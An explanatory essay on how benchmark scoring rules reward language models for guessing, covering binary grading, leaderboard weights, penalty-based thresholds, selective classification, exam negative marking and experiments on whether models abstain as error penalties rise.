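The more common binary grading is, the more this matters. Kalai and colleagues checked how ten prominent benchmarks, or standard tests, are graded. Eight came from two leaderboards that combine several tests, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, in which models try to fix 2,294 real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields.

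Nine of the ten benchmarks used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for instance, a broken fix and an admission of uncertainty both count as failures.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. An abstention can earn partial credit, but perhaps not enough. Under the rubric, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A grader that follows the rubric could therefore rate an invented answer above an honest "I don't know".

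The sample of ten tests is small and leaves out tests like SimpleQA that record abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that HELM's full collection includes some tests that accept "I don't know". They chose popular tests because they doubt that specialised hallucination tests can outweigh them. A developer can use a single test to stop a model from opening too many replies with "Certainly", since dropping the word hardly affects any other score. But abstaining lowers the score on every binary-graded test where the model might have guessed some answers correctly.

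### What one leaderboard counts now

The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind AA-Omniscience, now includes that test in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, as two separate components, accuracy and non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate). The technology news site VentureBeat reported the weights for version 4.0, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published those for version 4.1. The firm's version 5 announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026), and its current methodology page give the same figures for the latest weights.

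| Index version | Accuracy | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | 10% | 5% |

The two components started out equal, but accuracy now has twice the weight. That might seem to bring back the reward for guessing, and on this test it doesn't. Let *m* be a model's miss rate and *h* its hallucination rate. On a large test, replacing one abstention with a guess raises the expected index score only if the guess's chance of being right, *q*, satisfies

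$$q > \frac{1}{1+2m-h}$$

A correct guess raises accuracy, while a wrong one raises the hallucination rate. Since *m* can't exceed 1 and *h* can't be negative, a guess needs at least a one-in-three chance of being right to improve the expected score, so guessing a birthday at random always lowers it. For Gemini 4 Carbon, with *m* at about 0.41 and *h* at 0.11, the required chance is at least 58%.

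The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. If Claude Fable 5.1 replaced an abstention with a correct answer, its index score would barely change, because the gain in accuracy and the rise in its hallucination rate would roughly cancel out.

The other eight tests make up 85% of the index, and the Artificial Analysis methodology describes no credit for abstaining on any of them. One is HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam with a 10% weight. Models are prompted to give a confidence score with each answer, but the index uses only whether the answer is right.

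A model that became more cautious on both tests could still raise its index score. If it abstained on 100 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, and would have guessed 10% of those correctly, it would lose about 10 correct answers, or 0.1 points on the 100-point index. Cutting its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate from 50% to 30% would add a full point. For short factual questions, then, the worry that popular tests will outweigh a hallucination test seems overstated for this index. The worry is more convincing for coding, where a model that reports it can't make a change scores no better than one that submits a broken change.

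Artificial Analysis has also started to count hallucinations in some longer tasks outside the index. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives a score of zero on any task in which the model makes a material hallucination. This penalizes making things up when the model could have passed without doing so. If it had no chance of passing honestly, it would have scored zero anyway, so there is no added penalty. The firm's separate Artificial Analysis Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Such an option reduces guessing only if declining scores better than a wrong answer.

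### A mixed score that keeps the flaw

Combining accuracy with a measure that ignores abstentions doesn't always remove the reward for guessing. SimpleQA's single summary number is an example. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. They take the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either figure is low, and call the result the F-score. With *c* correct answers, *n* questions and *k* attempts, it simplifies to

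$$F=\frac{2}{\frac{n}{c}+\frac{k}{c}}=\frac{2c}{n+k}$$

Suppose the model now guesses on one question it had left unanswered, with probability *q* of being right. The number of attempts rises by one and the expected number of correct answers rises by *q*. The guess raises the expected F-score if

$$\frac{2(c+q)}{n+k+1}>\frac{2c}{n+k}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{c}{n+k}=\frac{F}{2}$$

So a model with an F-score of 0.30 gains from any guess with a better than 15% chance of being right.

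Wei and colleagues recognise part of this problem and credit Kalai with pointing it out. In their appendix, they write the same formula as $2c/(2c+2i+n)$, where *i* is the number of wrong answers and *n* counts only unanswered questions, and show that a guess with a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected score. This is correct but understates the incentive to guess. Since F can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, and it is much lower on a hard test like SimpleQA.

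In the original SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Opus got 23.5% of questions right and 36.9% wrong, and abstained on 39.6%, for an F-score of 29.3%. If it had guessed on all the questions it declined and been right on a fifth of them, its F-score would have risen to 31.4%, but its falsehood rate, as a share of all questions, would have nearly doubled to about 69%.

The threshold for guessing also depends on how good the model already is. Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, would have gained from guesses with just over a 4% chance of being right, while o1-preview, with 44.8%, needed more than 22%. Weaker models can therefore gain from less likely guesses, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to be careful. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative without this loophole.

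### Whether grading causes hallucination

Observation 1 identifies the best strategy for getting a high score, but it doesn't show that any particular model learned to guess because of benchmark scores. For that to happen, developers would have to rely on such scores heavily enough, when training models or choosing between versions, for the small advantage of guessing to affect a model's behavior.

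Kalai and colleagues offer some evidence that developers care about these scores. Google's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same tests. This makes it plausible that the scores influence development but doesn't show how much they shaped a given model. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and says only that they encourage guessing.

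The paper also gives a different explanation for where the falsehoods come from. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large amount of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect the model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Grading can therefore explain at most why later training doesn't remove these errors.

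Differences between companies suggest that the pressure to score well on benchmarks doesn't fully determine how often models abstain. In the 2024 SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75% of questions and GPT-4o mini on 0.9%. Both were small models facing the same public leaderboards, so something else must account for most of that gap. OpenAI later produced a model that abstains on about half of SimpleQA's questions, even though the popular benchmarks hadn't changed. Developers can evidently train models to abstain more, but right-or-wrong grading could still make them less willing to, because it makes a cautious model look worse.

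Some critics blame human preferences more than right-or-wrong grading. After pretraining, developers often ask people which of two replies is better and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people often choose a confident reply with a small error over an accurate reply that hedges, so the model learns to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading and also warns that training that rewards confidence and length over accuracy will favour detailed fabrications.

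This objection applies more to the proposed remedy than to the logic. If the people comparing replies give low marks to "I don't know", their ratings reward guessing much as a binary test does, and new scoring rules for benchmarks won't change those ratings. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Such training could reduce these falsehoods and still encourage guessing, since a rater is more likely to notice a conspiracy theory than a wrong opening date for a town library. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the overall effect of this training on hallucination as still debated.

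GPT-4's calibration fits either explanation. Charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some replies over others. The charts don't show how much of this decline came from test scores and how much from human ratings.

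Developers may also have a commercial reason to discourage abstention, even if every benchmark penalised errors. People may stop using a chatbot that often says it doesn't know, especially if a rival gives a false answer and they never discover the error. Better benchmarks might still help by showing customers which chatbot is wrong more often.

### Whether models can tell when they are guessing

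The most fundamental criticism is that a language model can't respond sensibly to these incentives because it can't distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer continues text according to statistical patterns. They say that where its training text is sparse, it fills the gap with something plausible and can't detect that it has done so. They accept that incentives may reduce how often models guess, but not that incentives can remove the underlying cause.

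Their main evidence comes from a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's proposed answer against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the answer fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. This is good evidence that an outside check can work where a suitable store of facts exists. It doesn't rule out other methods, and most questions people ask a chatbot aren't covered by such a store.

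A model can withhold an answer by writing "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that a model can learn to write this, although they also argue that a transformer can't withhold an answer because it must always produce more text. The disagreement is about whether a model can learn to write "I don't know" at the right times.

A model doesn't need to understand truth to decide when to abstain. It only needs an internal signal that tends to be lower when its answer is wrong, and there is fairly good evidence that such signals exist. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that answers were more often right when models stated higher confidence or repeated the same answer more often. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call this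 a statistical regularity rather than knowledge, but even if they are right, a regularity is enough for deciding when to abstain.

A related argument is that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can avoid falsehoods by abstaining. Their example is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This counterexample is valid, but the system is more like the Licensing Oracle than a chatbot people would want to use.

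Models' poor estimates of their own accuracy limit what better grading can achieve. The models that Wei and colleagues tested consistently overstated their confidence. A model that assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only half the time will answer too often, even under a scoring rule that makes abstaining the better choice when an answer has a 50% chance of being right.

Correcting other errors takes a more capable model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A penalty for errors might have led DeepSeek-V3 to abstain, but the user still wouldn't have had the answer.

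## Scoring rules that charge more for an error than for silence

A test can remove the reward for guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. The size of the deduction determines the confidence threshold, the probability of being correct above which answering scores better on average than saying "I don't know". An evaluator can therefore choose a threshold and calculate the deduction from it.

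### Deriving the penalty

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. If a system's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $p-k(1-p)$. In their OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues set $k$ to $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the threshold. The expected score is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

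For any threshold below 1 the denominator is positive, so answering beats abstaining exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 |

The preprint misprints the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2. A penalty of $k$ corresponds to a threshold of $t=k/(1+k)$, so a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A threshold of 0 is ordinary binary grading. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point per error, so its threshold is 50%.

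The penalty for an error rises steeply as the threshold approaches 100%. At 99% it is 99 points, so flaws in the test start to matter. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have problems such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources. A system that knew every fact in the test but was marked wrong on those 3% would score 70 per 100 questions with a penalty of 9, but −200 with a penalty of 99. A system that never answers would score 0, so a threshold close to 100% needs a test with far fewer flawed questions than SimpleQA.

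### Two other versions of the rule

Other scoring rules create the same incentive with different point values. Terven and colleagues give $1-t$ for a correct answer and deduct $t$ for a wrong one. Moon describes a 2026 version of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues that deducts no points and instead gives $t$ for an abstention and zero for an error.

| Version | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Expected gain from answering instead of abstaining |
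|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint | $1$ | $0$ | $-t/(1-t)$ | $(p-t)/(1-t)$ |
| Terven and colleagues | $1-t$ | $0$ | $-t$ | $p-t$ |
| 2026 version | $1$ | $t$ | $0$ | $p-t$ |

In every row, the gain is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. Multiplying the preprint's points by $1-t$ gives the points that Terven and colleagues use, and adding $t$ to those gives the 2026 version. Neither step changes whether answering or abstaining is better, or how two systems rank on the same questions at the same threshold.

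The two versions can still give very different impressions of the same results. With a threshold of 75%, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results (22 correct, 26 wrong and 52 abstentions per 100 questions) come to −56 points in the preprint's version and 61 in the 2026 version. A system that always abstains would get 75 in the 2026 version, so 61 is a poor score even though it looks respectable out of 100. Evaluators should report the always-abstain baseline beside the result, whichever version they use.

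### What the penalty does to two models

The same SimpleQA counts, with 24 right and 75 wrong for the older o4-mini, give these scores per 100 questions under the preprint's version.

| Penalty for an error | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

With no penalty for errors, o4-mini scores higher. But it gives 49 more wrong answers than the cautious model and only two more correct ones, so it falls behind once the penalty for an error exceeds 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04. Someone who considers errors only slightly worse than abstentions could therefore prefer the cautious model.

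From a penalty of 1 upwards, both models do worse than a system that never answers. Terven and colleagues give a formula that explains why. In their version, the average score equals coverage multiplied by the difference between the share of attempts that are right and the threshold:

$$U_t=\text{coverage}\times(\text{share of attempts right}-t)$$

A system therefore beats the baseline only if that share is above the threshold. The share is 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, so neither beats the baseline at a threshold of 50%.

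Wei and colleagues made the same point about a penalty of 9, under which a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero. None of the models they tested in 2024 did. Newer models can do better, at least on other tests. Gemini 4 Carbon's implied results on AA-Omniscience, about 59% right and fewer than 5% wrong, would keep its score above zero even with a penalty of 9. Claude Fable 5.1, with about 68% right and 22% wrong, would score just above zero with a penalty of 3 and far below zero with a penalty of 9.

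A system that accurately estimated how likely each of its answers was to be right, and followed the rule, would never have a negative expected score. A clearly negative score therefore means that the system gave answers it should have withheld. It may have overestimated its chances of being right, or it may not have been told the penalty for an error. The second explanation could apply to both models in the table, because the penalties here are applied after the models have replied.

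### Chow's rule and selective classification

The threshold rule is much older than language models. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* describes the best way to decide when a pattern recognition system, which sorts inputs such as images into categories, should reject an input instead of classifying it.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 for an error, $c$ for a rejection and 0 for a correct classification. If the most likely category has probability $p$, choosing it has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the system should reject the input when $p$ is at most the threshold $t = 1-c$. Subtracting each penalty from 1 gives 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for a rejection and 0 for an error, which is the 2026 version of the scoring rule.

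Charoenphakdee and colleagues also point out that following this rule takes little information. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.2, the system only has to determine whether its best answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. It makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%, so telling those two cases apart can't improve its score.

Chow's rule requires someone to set penalties for errors and rejections. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) argue that this is often hard. They give the example of a self-driving system that decides when to disengage, where someone would have to set the penalty for returning control to a driver who may not be paying attention. They instead let the user choose an acceptable error rate among the inputs that the system does classify. This is the wrong-per-attempt rate, which their field calls selective risk.

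Their method starts with a trained network that gives a confidence figure with each classification. They run it on labelled images and search for a confidence cutoff above which the error rate stays within the target, with a margin for chance. The network then classifies only images above the cutoff. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, their network classified about 93.5% of images correctly when it had to classify them all. With a target of 1% errors, it classified 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. The guarantee of meeting the target has a 0.1% chance of failing, provided that new images resemble the labelled ones.

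This only requires that classifications with higher confidence be right more often. If those with a confidence of 99% are right only 90% of the time, this will show up in the labelled images and the cutoff will move up. A language model instructed to answer only when it is more than 90% sure gets no such correction, so its confidence also has to be accurate.

### Negative marking in examinations

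Schools and universities have long used penalties to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues list examinations that have used such penalties or given equivalent credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. *Brave boys and play it safe girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2021) studied about 10,000 maths tests that rewarded blank answers on half the questions and treated them like wrong answers on the other half.

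The traditional penalty is smaller than those in the preprint. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* describes "formula scoring", which deducts $1/(n-1)$ of a point for a wrong answer to a question with $n$ options. With five options, the deduction is a quarter of a point and the confidence threshold for answering is 20%, the chance of guessing correctly at random. A blind guess therefore gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out even one option gains on average by answering.

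This formula would do almost nothing on the open questions that are common in tests of language models. A birthday has 365 possible answers, so a wrong date would lose 1/364 of a point, and any hint about the right month would make a guess worthwhile. The formula removes the expected gain from random guessing, but it doesn't require a model to be reasonably sure before it answers. An evaluator who wants that has to choose a higher threshold on other grounds.

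Negative marking is also known to give different marks to students with the same knowledge, because some are more willing to take a risk. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment with practice questions from an American history test, in which everyone answered every question when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups were equally knowledgeable and confident. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

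The effect on marks is less clear. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, analysed Turkey's university entrance examination and found that women and high-ability students were more averse to risk, but that this had little effect on scores. A column about the research on the economics site VoxEU explains that the estimated cutoffs for answering, 26% and 27%, were so close that the difference mattered only when the chance that a student's best option was correct fell between them. Both are somewhat above 20%, the cutoff that would maximise expected marks with a quarter-point penalty. The column also reports that raising the penalty from a quarter of a point to a full point improved accuracy about as much as lengthening the examination from 45 to 70 questions.

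Dutch medical schools provide evidence of a larger effect. They replaced a 200-question test, on which students could choose a question mark for zero points, with one that lacked this option. van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, followed 5,914 students who took both. Among students with similar scores on the old test, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the new one. An increase of one standard deviation in unanswered questions went with a score 0.47 standard deviations higher for first-years and 0.22 higher for fifth-years. This suggests that cautious students had been withholding answers they could have got right. However, the students took most of the new tests later, and the pattern varied a lot between subgroups and reversed in part of the fifth year.

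*The don't know option in progress testing* describes a trade-off between bias and random error. Penalizing wrong answers makes marks partly reflect students' willingness to answer, but removing the penalty adds noise from lucky guesses. The paper suggests that marking without a penalty may suit a test of knowledge alone, while formula scoring, which includes the penalty, may be better if the test should also show how well students judge what they know.

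An AI system's willingness to answer strongly affects how many falsehoods users see, so it is more than a source of bias. Still, a penalised score is not a measure of knowledge, because a model that knows a lot can score badly by answering too freely or holding back too much.

### Why the model should know the threshold

Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to include the confidence threshold and the points for each outcome in every question's instructions. An evaluator might, for example, tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They compare this to exams where students know the marking scheme in advance.

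Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. On 40 of them its best answer has a 95% chance of being right, on 30 a 70% chance, and on the other 30 a 20% chance. The table shows the expected score for three fixed strategies and for a model that adjusts to the threshold.

| When the model answers | Right / wrong / abstained | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 65 / 35 / 0 | 65 | 30 | −40 | −250 |
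| If at least 70% sure | 59 / 11 / 30 | 59 | 48 | 26 | −40 |
| If at least 95% sure | 38 / 2 / 60 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| If surer than the stated threshold | Varies | 65 | 48 | 32 | 20 |

All four have the same knowledge, and no fixed habit scores best at every penalty. If the evaluator keeps the penalty secret, the ranking depends partly on which developer guessed it. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can score best at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues make this argument and add that developers are unlikely to agree on the right hidden penalty but could accept a stated one, even if it were somewhat arbitrary.

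The preprint calls adjusting correctly to every threshold "behavioural calibration". The model has to answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain otherwise (the preprint's own sentence has this the wrong way round). It doesn't have to state a probability. Evaluators can check for behavioural calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

Kalai and colleagues would add thresholds to existing popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench, instead of only building new hallucination tests.

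One drawback of stating the threshold is that the test then measures whether a model can follow an instruction about risk as well as whether it can judge its own answers, and a model may ignore the threshold. Most users also never mention one, so measuring how often a chatbot misleads the public requires results from ordinary prompts too.

### Who should choose the threshold

In principle the threshold should come from the consequences. If a right answer is worth $B$ more than silence and a wrong one is worth $H$ less, the penalty is $H/B$ and the threshold is

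$$t=\frac{H}{H+B}$$

Suppose someone needs the opening date of the Port Ellery library for a plaque. A correct date saves a £10 trip to the archive, and a wrong one means spending £190 on a new plaque, so the confidence threshold for answering is 190/200, or 95%. Someone brainstorming might gain 20 minutes from a good suggestion and lose one minute checking a bad one, so the threshold is about 5%. At that threshold, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini would score almost the same.

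The same question about the same library can therefore require very different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Wei and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and leave it to people with a particular use in mind.

That seems the right place to leave the choice of penalty for a general test. A hospital or a law firm knows far more than a benchmark's designers about how much harm an error would do in its work, and a certifying body could set one threshold for a defined use, such as advice on medicines. A developer has to pick a default for a general chatbot, but it shouldn't choose the penalty for its own published results after seeing them. In the invented example, each of the three fixed habits scores best under some penalty, so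 a developer that chose the penalty afterwards could decide which habit came first.

An organisation that can't decide how heavily to penalise errors can set a limit instead. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do this. The first caps the error rate among attempts and maximises coverage within that cap. The second sets a minimum coverage and minimises the error rate, which might suit a help desk whose staff can take over only three calls in ten.

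A cap on errors is easy to explain, but it is looser than a threshold of the same size. Suppose a system can give 900 answers that are each 99% likely to be right, and the cap is 5% errors. It expects 9 errors, so it can add 80 answers that are each only 50% likely to be right and still meet the cap, with 49 expected errors in 980 answers. A 95% threshold would rule out all 80. If every wrong answer could do serious harm, the threshold is safer because it doesn't let a system offset unreliable answers to hard questions by answering easy ones.

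### Scores at several thresholds

Since users need different thresholds, an evaluator might report results for a range of them. If the model gives only one set of replies, without confidence figures, a curve of scores adds nothing to the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The preprint's score is the number of correct answers minus the penalty times the number of wrong ones, so readers can calculate it from those counts for any penalty.

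When a system gives a confidence figure with each reply, evaluators can learn more by moving the cutoff and plotting the error rate against coverage. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends measures that capture this trade-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two ways of measuring the same network's confidence on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the network classified 60% of the images, its error rate was 10% with one measure and more than 20% with the other. Because the network was the same in both cases, the whole difference came from how well each measure identified the network's mistakes.

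Alternatively, an evaluator can ask the questions again with a different threshold in the instructions each time. This takes more model runs, but it tests the model's own decisions instead of a cutoff that someone else applies. Terven and colleagues did this with 200 questions from each of two datasets at six thresholds between 60% and 95%. Moon points out that a model whose beliefs stay the same should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, which provides a simple check on such results.

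Averaging the curve into a single number still involves a choice about thresholds, because versions of the rule that rank models the same way at each threshold can rank them differently on the average. The invented models that answer when at least 70% or 95% sure show this when their scores are averaged over the four penalties in the table. The more cautious model scores higher in the preprint's version (31.5 to 23.3) but lower with the points that Terven and colleagues use (16.5 to 21.4). The preprint's version gives much more weight to high thresholds, where it can deduct 9 points for an error, while the other never deducts more than 1. An evaluator who wants one overall figure should therefore state both the thresholds and the points, and publish the separate scores so that readers can use the one closest to their own needs.

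## Whether systems abstain more when errors cost more

Stating a confidence threshold is useful only if models act on it. A model that follows the threshold should abstain on more questions as it rises, starting with those the model is least likely to get right. Some large models abstain more, but not enough. The small open models that researchers have studied most closely barely respond to the threshold, and the wording of the instruction affects them far more.

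### Changing the wording and changing the threshold

Moon ran the most detailed test, on the 12 checkpoints described earlier. They come from OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 and have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The prompts stated the 2026 version of the scoring rule, in which an abstention earns a score equal to the threshold.

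At a threshold of 75%, where an error loses three points, all 12 checkpoints scored below the always-abstain baseline, with averages from −0.23 to −1.08. These scores don't prove that the models ignored the rule. When instructed never to abstain, they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly, and a model with accuracy this low could apply the rule and still score badly because it overestimated its chance of being right.

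To find out what the models were responding to, Moon varied the threshold and the wording separately on 500 of the questions. The change in wording was the "I abstain" line mentioned earlier. The table shows how often the models abstained at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

| Model | Rule alone | Rule plus "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (final) | 80 / 70 / 68% | 97 / 97 / 98% |
| Tulu 3 (final) | 8 / 4 / 3% | 82 / 76 / 78% |
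| OLMo 2 (final) | 5 / 6 / 5% | 95 / 94 / 94% |
| SmolLM3 (final) | 12 / 10 / 8% | 92 / 93 / 94% |
| Mean of all 12 | 24 / 20 / 19% | 93 / 91 / 92% |

At the 75% threshold, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, a much larger effect than changing the threshold had. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered mean abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, so if anything the models abstained slightly less when the rule required more certainty.

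Other wording changes also had large effects. With no scoring rule, the "I abstain" line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. At the 75% threshold, replacing the rule with permission to say "I don't know" produced 55% abstention, while asking the model to reply in a few words lowered it to 9%.

The models abstained just as much at the 50% threshold, where the rule asks for much less caution, so the 91% figure alone doesn't show that they became cautious because errors were heavily penalized. At the 50% threshold, the models answered 7% of the questions, while a better-informed policy that Moon built from the models' own self-assessments answered 46% and got 71% of those right.

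OLMo 3 could also have abstained so often because it followed the rule and had very low confidence in its answers. A model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would abstain on almost every question at every threshold. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and when forced to answer those questions, it was right only 32% of the time, which is consistent with this explanation. The abstention rate can't distinguish low confidence from a habit of writing "I abstain" whenever the prompt offers the phrase.

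### Decisions that no fixed belief can explain

An evaluator can catch some violations without knowing how confident the model is. Suppose the model gives its date for the Port Ellery library an 80% chance of being right. It should answer at confidence thresholds of 50% and 75%, and abstain at 90%. If it gives the date a 60% chance, it should answer only at the 50% threshold. If it declines at 50% and answers at 90%, no level of confidence in the date can justify both decisions.

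Moon applied this monotonicity check across five thresholds from 50% to 99%. Under the rule alone, decisions failed the check on an average of 13.5% of questions. The failure rate was 1.4% for one checkpoint of OLMo 2 and 40.1% for the final OLMo 3.

A model that always answers or always abstains never reverses itself, so it can pass without following the rule. OLMo 2 did well mainly because it answered nearly everything. With the "I abstain" line, the average failure rate fell to 2%, largely because the models declined almost every question.

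Failures are harder to excuse, although a higher stated threshold might change what the model believes, and some decisions may be unstable. Instability seems a plausible explanation for OLMo 3. Moon drew five replies to each of 100 questions at the same threshold, with some randomness in word choice, and all five agreed on whether to answer for only 45 questions. A model this unstable can't apply a threshold reliably, even if it understands the instruction.

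In another experiment, each prompt included the model's own answer and the probability that it was correct, and the model had to choose whether to give that answer or abstain. Moon scored responsiveness so that ignoring the threshold gives 0 and following it exactly gives 1. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

The final OLMo 3 moved in the right direction as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. Its switching point, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, rose from 55% to 68%. Tulu 3's estimated switching point fell from 11% to 5%.

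Replacing the real question with an abstract choice raised average responsiveness to 0.18, and the final Tulu 3 reached 0.48. So at least one of these models could compare the two percentages to some extent, but mostly didn't when given a real question and its own answer. This may be partly because Tulu 3 also relied on its own estimate of whether the answer was right, and gave that estimate about as much weight as the probability in the prompt.

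### Larger models

The pattern persisted in eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by −0.6 to +4.8 percentage points. Qwen3-14B responded fairly well when the prompt supplied a probability (0.46 on the same scale), but its abstention rate on real questions rose by only 3.4 points. Under the rule alone, OLMo 2 32B beat the always-abstain baseline at the 75% threshold with a score of +0.33, but it abstained on 40%, 36% and 37% of questions as the threshold rose. It scored well because it could answer more questions correctly and was reasonably good at selecting which ones to answer, not because it adjusted to the rule.

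In the 2026 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues tested four of the most capable models of the time. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike the small models. They still scored below the always-abstain baseline at 75% and 90%. The table lists their scores with those of two of the small models. A correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.

| Model | Score at 75% | Score at 90% |
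|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| OLMo 3 (final) | −0.36 | −1.17 |
| Tulu 3 (final) | −1.95 | −6.17 |

Gemini 3 Pro came close to breaking even at 75% but had the worst result of the four at 90%, where an error loses nine points. The larger models had evidently adjusted in the right direction, but not by enough.

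OLMo 3's scores look almost competitive because it abstained so often. At the 75% threshold, it abstained on 88% of its questions and got all 24 of its answers wrong, yet its score was near GPT-5's. The comparison is rough because the small models answered 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, while the four larger ones answered the full original set and had a different grader.

Developers have since released stronger models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon. Its AA-Omniscience results show that it can abstain well, but they came from one fixed instruction, so they do not show whether it would abstain more if errors were penalized more heavily.

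GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also abstained more when the confidence threshold was higher. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers. They first measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to those answers. In a separate run, they added a fifth option for abstaining and told the model to choose it if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Confidence and the stated threshold predicted abstention about equally well, and both predicted it far better than the difficulty of the question did.

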